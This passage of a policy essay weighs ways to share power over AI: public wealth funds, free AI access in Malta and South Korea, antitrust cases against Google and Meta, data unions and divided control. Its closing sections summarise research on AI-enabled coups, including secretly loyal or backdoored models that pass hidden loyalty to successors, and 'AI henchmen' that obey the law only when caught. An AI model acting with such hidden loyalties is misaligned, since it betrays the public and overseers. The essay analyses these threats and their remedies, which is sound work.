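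The source of the cash is also unclear. A fund that holds $7 trillion in shares can pay out $350 billion a year only if the companies pay large dividends or the fund sells some of its shares. Several AI companies don't yet make a profit. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years, along with its share of the votes. American Action Forum describes the stake as permanently fixed at 50 percent, which would seem to rule out such sales. The commission might also reduce the payments by doing its job, for instance by delaying a profitable but dangerous product.

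### How Norway votes its shares

Norway has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, which The Fulcrum values at $2.1 trillion. A branch of the central bank manages it under rules the finance ministry sets. The fund invests only outside Norway and may generally hold no more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any company, though it usually holds far less. It votes at nearly all the shareholder meetings of companies it invests in and publishes its votes five days in advance.

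In November 2025 Norway's wealth fund voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, but more than three-quarters of the votes approved it. The fund's votes can embarrass a company's management or add to other investors' opposition, but they can't stop a majority. The fund votes as a long-term investor, whereas Sanders's representatives would put public goals ahead of returns.

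Norway also paid for its shares. According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that Norway's fund and Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend, both saved money from natural resources that the government already owned or controlled. Sanders replies in effect that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge. That is a reason for the public to share in the profits, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount.

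### Would a government regulate companies it owns?

DeHaven's main objection is that the US government cannot be neutral towards AI companies in which it owns a stake, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same conflict over OpenAI's offer. A company might even welcome the government as an owner. American Action Forum suggests that firms could use the connection to win public contracts or push for rules that keep out new competitors.

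The temptation would grow with the size of the stake. Suppose a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100, and people would complain to politicians. With a 5 percent stake in OpenAI alone, the payment would fall by about 60 cents.

Governments that own no shares already face some of this conflict, because they tax company profits. A fund makes the loss easier to see, especially if it sends every voter a cheque.

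Supporters of a fund can answer that an independent manager and a wide spread of investments would limit the conflict. If the fund's managers can't instruct regulators, and regulators' budgets don't depend on its returns, officials have less reason to protect AI companies. A fund that also owns banks, hospitals and farms loses money when an AI system damages them, so a rule that costs AI companies $10 billion and prevents $20 billion of damage elsewhere could leave the fund richer. The fund OpenAI proposed in April would invest in the wider economy, so it would have less of a conflict than a fund that held only AI shares.

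Norway's experience suggests that this answer is only partly right, because voters and politicians still care about a fund's returns when its manager is independent. Norway's fund is independent and owns shares in thousands of companies, but large American technology firms make up a good part of its value. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules on selling shares while it reviewed them, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of those firms.

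A fund that owns small stakes in many companies can't outvote the other shareholders in any of them. But a stake large enough to give the public a veto over an AI company would also give the government the most to lose financially by using it. To avoid this conflict, a diversified fund could hold non-voting shares and pay the dividend, while a separate public body with no claim on the profits had the power to block a dangerous release or reopen a closed account.

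## Does access to AI for everyone share power?

A government can share AI itself instead of the profits from it. With a capable AI system, people who can't afford a lawyer, a tutor or an accountant can get help that only richer people used to have. This narrows the gap between richer and poorer people, and may also help poorer people stand up to an employer or an official. How much power they gain depends on who can take the AI away, change it, or watch what they do with it.

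### Four kinds of access

A subsidised subscription gives people a commercial AI account for free or at a discount. They decide what to ask, but the company can replace the model, change what it refuses to do and keep records of their conversations. They lose access if the company closes the account or whoever is paying stops.

In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman imagined a "universal basic compute" that would give everyone a slice of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, to use, sell or donate to cancer research. OpenAI would still control the model. People would have more control if they received computing time they could use to run any model, although the data centre could still cut them off. Those short of money would probably sell their slices, leaving them with only a small cash payment.

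A government can also run or commission a public AI service. Voters have some influence over its rules, which they don't have over a company's. But people would ask a state service about their taxes, their health and perhaps their politics, and officials might be able to read those questions.

Users have the most control over open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine.

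| Form of access | Who can withdraw it? | Who can change it? | Who can watch its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised subscription | The company, or whoever pays | The company | The company |
| Personal computing allotment | The data centre or the government | The user, if she can choose the model | Possibly the data centre |
| Public AI service | The government | The government and its contractors | The government and its contractors, unless law or design prevents it |
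| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Nobody, once she has a copy | The user | Nobody, if she runs it offline |

### What Malta and South Korea offer

In May 2026 Malta became the first country to offer every citizen ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, for free. People must first take a course on using AI that the University of Malta developed, and OpenAI (2026) says the free subscription lasts one year. More than 29,000 people signed up in the first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished the course, in a country of more than half a million people.

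The Maltese public can't check what the government agreed to with OpenAI. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that the government refused to publish the contract because it contains commercially sensitive information. The minister offered to let one opposition member of parliament read it in confidence.

South Korea plans to provide AI access in a form closer to a public service. Its AI for All programme is due to launch on 15 December 2026 and, according to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026), will run through 2030. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, have built chatbots and agents that connect to government systems. People will be able to use a messenger app, phone call or text to ask the agents to book or pay for things, according to *Korea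 to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026).

The Korean government wants people to rely less on foreign AI companies, which could raise prices or end a service without consulting anyone, according to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* on its news site. Koreans may have to accept a slightly weaker product in return. The science minister put the public service's quality at almost 90 percent of that of some paid foreign services, AsiaOne reports in *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The service will also detect users' locations. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested paying a "data dividend" to people who share records of how they use AI, which would let someone monitor that use.

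Free and unlimited AI for a whole country needs a lot of computing power. In July the Korean government planned to give each operator 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimates that 256 chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day if each asked four short questions of a medium-sized model. Agents that carry out long tasks would use much more, and it was unclear how the operators would cover the cost. If Korea instead divided the time on three sets of 256 chips equally among its residents, each would get about 1.3 seconds of one chip's time a day, enough to generate around 13,000 tokens at the speed Nam assumes.

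### Is AI like literacy or electricity?

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper compares wider access to AI with past efforts to spread literacy, electricity and the internet, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. The paper calls for free or low-cost options so that everyone can take part in the economy. In August 2025, the company's policy chief argued for a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, saying that other rights will follow from it.

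Literacy and electricity are different models for AI. Nobody can take away a person's ability to read, or raise its price once she depends on it. A power company can cut her off, but in many places the law obliges it to serve every household in its area and regulates its prices. A free ChatGPT subscription can be withdrawn or become more expensive, and so far it lacks the legal protections that electricity has in those places. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that when regulators think of AI as infrastructure like electricity, they focus on how people use it and not enough on who controls it.

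Tech Policy Press objects that the public would subsidise private services. It contrasts OpenAI's proposal with CalCompute, a public computing cluster included in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that OpenAI opposed. But most of the bill concerned safety rules for AI companies, so OpenAI's opposition is weak evidence that it disliked public computing.

### Do weaker performers catch up?

In some jobs, AI helps the least skilled people most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled improved by about 30 percent, while the best became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

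The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, so it could pass on the best agents' habits to the others. The agents became more equal because some of the know-how that had made the best of them valuable was now in software that none of them controlled.

Kenyan business owners had the opposite experience. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave an AI adviser on WhatsApp to a random subset of 640 entrepreneurs. They found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by just over 15 percent, while struggling owners did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the stronger owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

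Stronger students also gained more in a trial in Nigerian secondary schools. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, randomly offered students six weeks of after-school English lessons with an AI tutor and a teacher to guide them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. Students at all levels benefited, but girls and those who already had good marks gained most. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the teachers and the added study time.

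Free access therefore seems to narrow gaps when the AI supplies the skill that weaker performers lack, and to widen them when people need good judgment to use its advice. These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. An agent that runs the whole business might help a struggling owner more than an AI adviser did, because she would have fewer decisions to get wrong. None of the studies measured whether users gained power over the company that supplied the AI.

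### Better off but more dependent

Suppose Keyland's company gave every resident a better AI model for free. All residents would be more productive, and the poorest might gain most. Public offices would probably stop accepting paper forms, since everyone could now apply through the AI, and the last independent accountants might go out of business. Losing an account would then harm residents more than before, so the company's ability to close accounts would give it more power over them, even though they were all better off.

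People can also lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary AI chatbot scored 48 percent higher on math practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent lower on an exam after the researchers took it away. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm.

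A subsidy can make dependence worse if it goes to a single company. Few people would pay for a rival's AI while the subsidized one is free, so the rival may leave the market. When the contract ends and the company asks for more money, the government may then find it hard to refuse.

Dependence isn't always domination. Most people couldn't cope for long without running water, but they are not at the mercy of their water company if the law stops it from disconnecting them arbitrarily. Likewise, people can rely on free AI without being dominated by its provider if they can leave the service or enforce a right to keep using it.

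### How to protect people who depend on AI

Portability lets people take their data to a rival company. The European Union's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and bans them from charging for this from January 2027. For AI, a useful portability rule would cover a person's conversation history, her instructions to her agents and the permissions that let them use her bank account or email. Portability can't help people in Keyland until there is a second company they can switch to.

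A legal right to service protects people who can't leave. Under EU law, anyone living legally in the EU can open a basic bank account, and the bank can close it only for reasons listed in the law, such as deliberate illegal use. In most cases the bank must give its reasons two months before closing the account and tell the customer how to complain. A similar rule for AI accounts would give Keyland's residents most of what they lack, if a court or regulator could enforce it. The company could still make the service worse for everyone, so the law would also need to set a minimum quality.

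South Korea is trying to keep several providers in business. Each operator must use Korean models for at least half its service and give at least 30 percent of its model usage to Korean models from other companies. A user who dislikes Kakao's service can try KT's. But the government supports all the operators with chips from the same American company, so one problem could affect them all at once.

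A public option gives people an alternative if AI companies treat them badly. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights and training methods are public. Anyone can keep a copy, so a future Swiss government couldn't withdraw it. A public service that runs only on the state's computers would need independent courts and privacy rules to restrain officials.

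### Equal AI in disputes with the state

Amodei has proposed a form of access as a remedy for domination. He thinks people and organisations facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. For instance, a shopkeeper under tax investigation could have an AI check the evidence and draft her reply.

Governments are already getting advanced AI cheaply, through discounts that the people their agencies investigate do not get. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to waive its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for US federal agencies and to halve their usage charges. It extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that the state's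 agencies can now use ChatGPT on such terms, months after a similar deal for Anthropic's Claude.

Amodei suggests three places in US law where the right could go, and the choice would determine whom it protects. The Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer covers only criminal cases, so it wouldn't help someone who loses a disability benefit. The Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies but not state ones. The constitutional guarantee of due process applies to both federal and state agencies, though courts would have to decide which disputes are serious enough to qualify.

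An equally capable model may not be enough for a fair contest. A prosecutor could run a thousand copies for a month while the defendant had one for an afternoon, so the right would have to cover computing power too. If both sides used the same company's AI, the defendant would also need a guarantee that the company wouldn't pass on her conversations. A government could reduce the cost by using weaker AI itself, which would still satisfy Amodei's principle.

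The right works only if someone independent hears the case. In Keyland, where no court can overrule the company, even the best AI lawyer would have no independent judge to persuade. Amodei's proposal also covers only government action, so it wouldn't apply when a company closed an account. The resident might even need that account to use the AI that would argue her case.

### What open weights leave with the companies

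A person who runs an open-weight model on her own computer doesn't need a company's permission to keep using it. The developer can't raise the price, read her questions or replace the model with one she likes less. She can retrain it if it refuses reasonable requests, but the ability to retrain models also makes misuse harder to prevent. Even people who never download a model may benefit, because companies are less able to mistreat customers who could switch to an open one.

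How much this helps depends partly on hardware. SK Telecom has developed one model with 500 billion parameters, or weights, and another with 7 billion. If each parameter takes half a byte, the small model needs about 3.5 gigabytes of memory and fits on an ordinary laptop. The large one needs about 250 gigabytes, more than a single B200 chip holds. Most people would have to rent machines to run it, and the owner of those machines could cut them off.

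Open-weight models also tend to lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. That hardly matters to someone writing a letter to her landlord, but it could matter a lot in a cyberattack or a race to develop better AI. The estimate covers only released models, and a company can use a stronger one privately before anyone else knows about it.

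Open weights give people control of their own copies but no say in the developer's later decisions, such as whether to keep its next model closed. Keyland's residents could use a downloaded model for their work, but they would still need the company's system to bank or see a doctor unless the law made those services accept other AI.

Even if every model were open, a company with a million chips could run a million copies while most people could run one. Public computing centres could reduce this difference. California revived its plan for CalCompute in a 2025 law, but so far it has only set up a group to design it. Giving each of California's roughly 39 million residents one minute of chip time a day would take about 27,000 chips running around the clock.

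## What can breaking up AI companies achieve?

Keyland's residents are at their AI company's mercy partly because it has no rival. A government could try to give them a choice by splitting the company or making it open its systems to competitors. These remedies come from antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. They can reduce a company's power over users, rivals and lawmakers, but US judges have recently refused to break up Google and Meta.

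### Where a few firms control AI

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application. It uses one of OpenAI's models, which runs in a cloud company's data centre on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

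Many companies sell AI applications, but most of them rely on a few firms for chips, cloud computing and models. Nvidia leads in AI chips, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Some companies work in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains its Gemini models and sells applications that use them. Its computing customers include Anthropic, a competitor in which it owns a stake. In a chip shortage, Google would have a reason to serve its own models first. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that firms in this position could copy their customers' products or make it hard for them to leave.

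### Four antitrust tools

Competition authorities can try to stop a company from buying a rival or a supplier. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up two months later. But a company can get much of the benefit of a merger without one. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models.

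Divestiture means making a company sell or spin off a business it owns, usually because the company has broken the law. In its lawsuit over Google's search engine, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped that demand in March 2025.

Structural separation applies to every firm at a given stage of the supply chain, whether or not it has broken the law. For example, Congress could bar large cloud companies from owning AI developers. Google would then have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. The Sanders bill contains a rule of this kind, which would separate AI from a company's other businesses.

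Governments can also regulate how a company treats competitors without breaking it up. An interoperability duty requires the company to make its products work with competitors' products. This could let a rival's AI agent open apps on an Android phone as easily as Google's Gemini can. A non-discrimination duty requires the company to treat competitors as well as it treats its own businesses. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own.

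Someone has to police these duties for as long as they last, because the company still gains by favouring its own business in the other layer. Splitting the two businesses into separate companies removes that incentive.

### Should governments act before a monopoly forms?

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to set rules in advance instead of suing companies after they do harm. They argue that delay gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power. They consider the supply chain's basic structure stable enough to regulate now, even though models change quickly. They also expect more companies to build new applications if firms lower in the supply chain have to serve everyone fairly.

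Antitrust cases can take years, as the Google search case shows. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, and took another year to choose remedies. Both sides appealed, and they asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

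Narechania has also argued that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of production, and two firms would divide the total quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are a classic example, because a second line beside the first is very expensive to build and carries few extra passengers. Training an AI model is also expensive, but each answer it then produces costs little. A company with a popular model may also collect more data from users, which helps it improve the model and attract still more users.

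Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of running ChatGPT at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. By the formula, one firm could still serve everyone more cheaply than two, for $6 billion instead of $7 billion, because two firms would each have to train a model. But a $1 billion training cost is unlikely to keep a rival out of a $13 billion market.

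Goldstein and Salib also think that rivals can stay close behind the leader for much less money. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later.

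As for user data, Goldstein and Salib argue that companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model tries to solve hard problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers have to build good problems and virtual environments for this, but they have little use for users' chats.

Goldstein and Salib would therefore do nothing about AI companies' market power for now, even if AI did turn out to be a natural monopoly. Temporary high profits reward a company for innovating, and cheaper competitors soon erode those profits. They particularly oppose regulating AI companies like electricity suppliers, because a regulator that sets prices and quality would have to guess which technical approach will work best.

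### What the market looks like in late 2026

The two sides disagree about how much it costs to compete, how fast followers catch up and whether user data gives the leader a lasting advantage. The race for the best public model supports Goldstein and Salib. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's latest model roughly tied the record score on an index of many benchmarks, eight days after Anthropic released the model that set it. The best open-weight models are still only months behind.

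Staying at the frontier costs far more than one training run, because companies also pay for researchers, failed experiments and chips. OpenAI's funding round in February 2026 raised $110 billion, more than eight times its revenue for 2025. Only a few companies can raise that much, even if many could afford to train last year's model.

Followers also depend on access to chips, which Goldstein and Salib leave out of their analysis. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because US rules restrict their chip imports. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for much of this use too. Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to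 a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

We also can't infer much from competition over public models about the models that companies keep to themselves. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A follower can't limit what a company does with a model that nobody else can use by undercutting the price of the models it sells.

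The case for early rules is therefore stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models. Rules that guaranteed rivals fair access to computing power would also protect the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on.

### Why judges refused to break up Google and Meta

The Justice Department and the FTC have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

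| Case | What the government wanted sold | Main reasons for refusing | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, September 2025 | Chrome, and possibly Android later | Google had not used them to break the law; AI had changed the market | No exclusive contracts; sharing of some search data |
| Meta, November 2025 | Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta had no current monopoly | Nothing |
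| Google advertising, September 2026 | Its ad exchange and its tool for publishers | Too complex, no committed buyer, milder rules would do | Equal treatment of rival tools for six years |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying companies to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. But Mehta didn't make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v Google search case*, he thought the government had not shown a strong enough causal link between Chrome and the harm to competition, or shown that milder remedies would fail.

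According to MLex, Mehta also wrote that "GenAI changed the course of this case", because AI companies had begun to compete with Google's search engine. His ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app, so Google can't pay phone makers to shut out other AI assistants. It can still pay to be the default, and the government has appealed that. State governments told the appeals court that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

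The advertising case concerned the tools that websites use to sell ad space. Google forced publishers who wanted access to its ad exchange, AdX, to also use its publisher tool, DFP. Judge Leonie Brinkema called this "coercive", but concluded that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She feared that AI would disrupt the industry before a breakup was complete.

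Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, adds that Brinkema faulted the government for not having found a buyer. Interested companies had said they couldn't commit before examining the business. Brinkema also accepted Google's argument that courts don't order divestiture for tying, which means making customers take one product to get another. She expected rules on data sharing and interoperability to achieve the same result as divestiture.

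DFP will have to work with other ad exchanges on the same terms as with AdX for six years. The government had asked for fifteen. Montoya, who favoured a breakup, points out that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair tactic with another. She also regrets that Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. Google has appealed. The Justice Department praised the order but has not ruled out appealing.

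In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that both judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. He notes that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the "most effective" of antitrust remedies and has said that hardship to the company is no reason to refuse it when milder measures won't work.

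The Meta case failed at an earlier stage. The FTC wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp more than a decade after they were made. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge James Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove a current or imminent violation, as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains. Past monopoly power wasn't enough, and by 2025 Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed.

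Boasberg's ruling can support either side of the argument about timing. TikTok weakened Meta's position without a breakup, as Goldstein and Salib would expect. But the FTC would have had a better chance if it had challenged the purchases when Meta made them.

Breaking up an AI company would be at least as hard for a court. Few companies could afford to buy even half of OpenAI, and most of those are technology giants. A court could avoid the need for a buyer by ordering a spin-off, which gives the company's shareholders shares in a new, separate company.

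The company may also have broken no law. US antitrust law lets a firm win a monopoly by making a better product, and punishes only unfair ways of gaining or keeping one. Google relies on this principle in its search appeal, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Keyland's company became indispensable by building the best AI, residents could be wholly at its mercy and still have no antitrust case, so their legislature would have to pass a new law.

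### What would change if Keyland split the company?

Suppose Keyland did pass such a law and split its AI company into three competing firms. Each could get a full copy of the AI model, which makes an AI company easier to divide than a railway. Chips and engineers can't be copied, so each firm would have a third of them.

A resident who lost her account with one firm could open one with another, so each firm would have a reason to treat her decently. New competitors could more easily get computing power or customers with three firms to approach. Lawmakers would also be freer, since no single firm could threaten to shut down the country's banks and hospitals over a law it disliked.

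A breakup has to create competing providers of the service people can't switch away from. If Keyland instead separated the company's data centres from its AI model, residents would still have only one AI to use. The separation would help them only if new AI developers then rented the data centres.

A breakup changes ownership much less. In a spin-off, every shareholder normally gets the same proportion of each new firm as they held in the original. The successors of Standard Oil, for example, began with the same owners. The founders in the earlier example would therefore have 53 percent of the votes in each of the three firms. They could appoint the same kind of directors at each one and discourage the firms from competing. To prevent this, a court could make the founders sell their shares in two of the three firms.

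A breakup also wouldn't do much about relative decline. Competition might lower prices, which would help everyone who uses AI, but the richest tenth of Ebblanders would keep their shares and most of their income. Inequality in Ebbland doubled even though the country already has five competing AI companies.

The three firms could still act together. Antitrust law forbids secret agreements between them, but US law generally lets firms copy one another without an agreement. If they all used their copies of the old model to decide which customers were too risky, they would probably reject the same people at first. A resident whose account was closed by one firm could then be refused by the other two and have no access to AI.

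A breakup also doesn't limit what the state can do with AI. Keyland's government could order all three firms to close a critic's account. It might even find three small firms easier to pressure than one large one, because it could give its contracts to whichever firm complied. A head of state who wanted AI systems that obeyed only him would need just one willing supplier.

Goldstein and Salib accept that even fierce competition can leave companies very powerful. In their scenario for 2045, the world economy has grown to $672 trillion and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profits to about 1 percent of revenue, or $100 billion each. None can overcharge its customers, but each has revenue equal to about 1.5 percent of world output and runs a large part of the world's work. Splitting each company into four would cut that share to about 0.4 percent per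 company, but it would not reduce the state's power over all sixteen.

### Bargaining with companies that stay whole

People can also gain power over a large company by organising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called this countervailing power in 1952, and gave trade unions as an example. A large employer may not worry if one worker threatens to leave, but it has to listen if all its workers do so together.

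Hollywood's writers used this power in 2023, when their union struck for almost five months and won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. The contract gave writers a limited control right over the use of AI in their own work, without breaking up the studios or transferring any shares.

Some economists and computer scientists want people who supply data to organise in the same way. A data union would negotiate with AI companies on behalf of thousands of writers, photographers or ordinary users. It could ask for payment and a say in how the companies use the data, and it could tell its members to withhold new material if talks failed.

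So far, people who supply data have had more success getting money than control. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. But the settlement covered only past conduct and gave authors no say over what Anthropic's models do.

Antitrust law can itself stop people from bargaining together against powerful companies. US law lets employees bargain through a union, but independent authors or publishers who agree on a price may be running an illegal cartel. Australia addressed a similar problem in 2021 with a law that let news publishers bargain jointly with Google and Facebook and provided for arbitration if talks failed. Both companies then made deals with publishers, but Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

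An AI company can also refuse to bargain if it no longer needs the data. If Goldstein and Salib are right about reinforcement learning, a strike by ordinary chatbot users would hardly slow the company's progress. Experts who write difficult training problems would have more leverage, as would news organisations, because a model can't learn about recent events by practising mathematics. That leverage would shrink if AI learned to write the problems or report the news.

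In Keyland, residents would find it hard to organise. They depend on the company too much to boycott it for long, and it could close the organisers' accounts. A data union there would need a law against retaliation and a court able to reopen accounts before it could safely make demands.

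## Who should be able to direct the most powerful AI systems?

Even after a breakup, each company could have one executive who controls its AI, and the government could give orders to all the companies. Another remedy is to divide control of each AI system so that nobody can redirect it alone.

### Means and motives

The idea comes from constitutional theory. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that anyone with power tends to abuse it and to extend it until something stops them, so power has to check power. He thought nobody could be free where one person or body made the laws, carried them out and judged disputes, because a judge who also wrote the laws would have arbitrary control over people's lives. He described political liberty as the peace of mind people have when they need not fear one another, which is close to Pettit's idea of freedom from domination.

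Running an AI service involves much the same jobs. Someone writes the model's rules, someone gives it instructions, and someone decides whether a particular use broke the rules. In Keyland the company does all three jobs.

Giving the jobs to different people may not be enough. In *Federalist 48* (1788), James Madison doubted that written limits on each branch, which he called "parchment barriers", would hold back people who wanted more power. A few days later, in *Federalist 51*, he argued that each branch needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to do so. They should also owe their jobs to the other branches as little as possible. If the legislature controlled judges' salaries, he wrote, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

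We can ask the same questions about anyone who is supposed to check an AI company or a government's use of AI: what she can stop, why she would want to stop it, who appoints her and who pays her.

### When orders no longer need people

Rulers have also faced a less formal check, their need for other people's help. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly or not at all. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to lift martial law within about three hours.

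In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) regard this dependence on a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. (O'Keefe also led the work on the windfall clause.) They worry that governments will replace officials with "AI henchmen", agents that serve their boss and obey the law only when he stands to lose more from getting caught than he would gain from breaking it. Human officials have their own reasons to refuse illegal orders, such as fear of prison.

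*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to a head of state or a chief executive. It could be secretly loyal to someone who had tampered with its training, and pass that loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a few people could have sole use of an AI system good enough to plan their strategy and develop their weapons.

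The report proposes different remedies for each of these dangers. To prevent open loyalty to one leader, developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers. No single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent secret loyalties, independent teams would search models for hidden aims, and strong security would stop anyone from altering a model unnoticed. To prevent exclusive access, developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. A legislature needs AI about as good as the executive's to keep up with it, so free chatbots for the public would not be enough.

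### What happened at OpenAI

The best-known test of a company's internal checks took place at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of its nonprofit governed the whole organisation and had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Within five days Altman was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

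OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the outside directors held no shares that might have made them hesitate. But they couldn't run the company without its staff or Microsoft's computers. The episode shows how weak legal power can be, though it doesn't show that the wrong side won. The employees also acted as a check on four directors who had tried to decide the company's future without explaining themselves.

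OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still has strong formal powers. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, report that a special "Class N" share gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The foundation also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", which the company's articles of incorporation do not define. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, and they want regulators to make OpenAI explain these powers to investors before it sells shares to the public.

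The Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still choose the board. Madison's point about pay is a reason to sell at least some of the stake. As a shareholder, the Foundation could lose money by blocking a dangerous product, and so could a government that owns AI shares.

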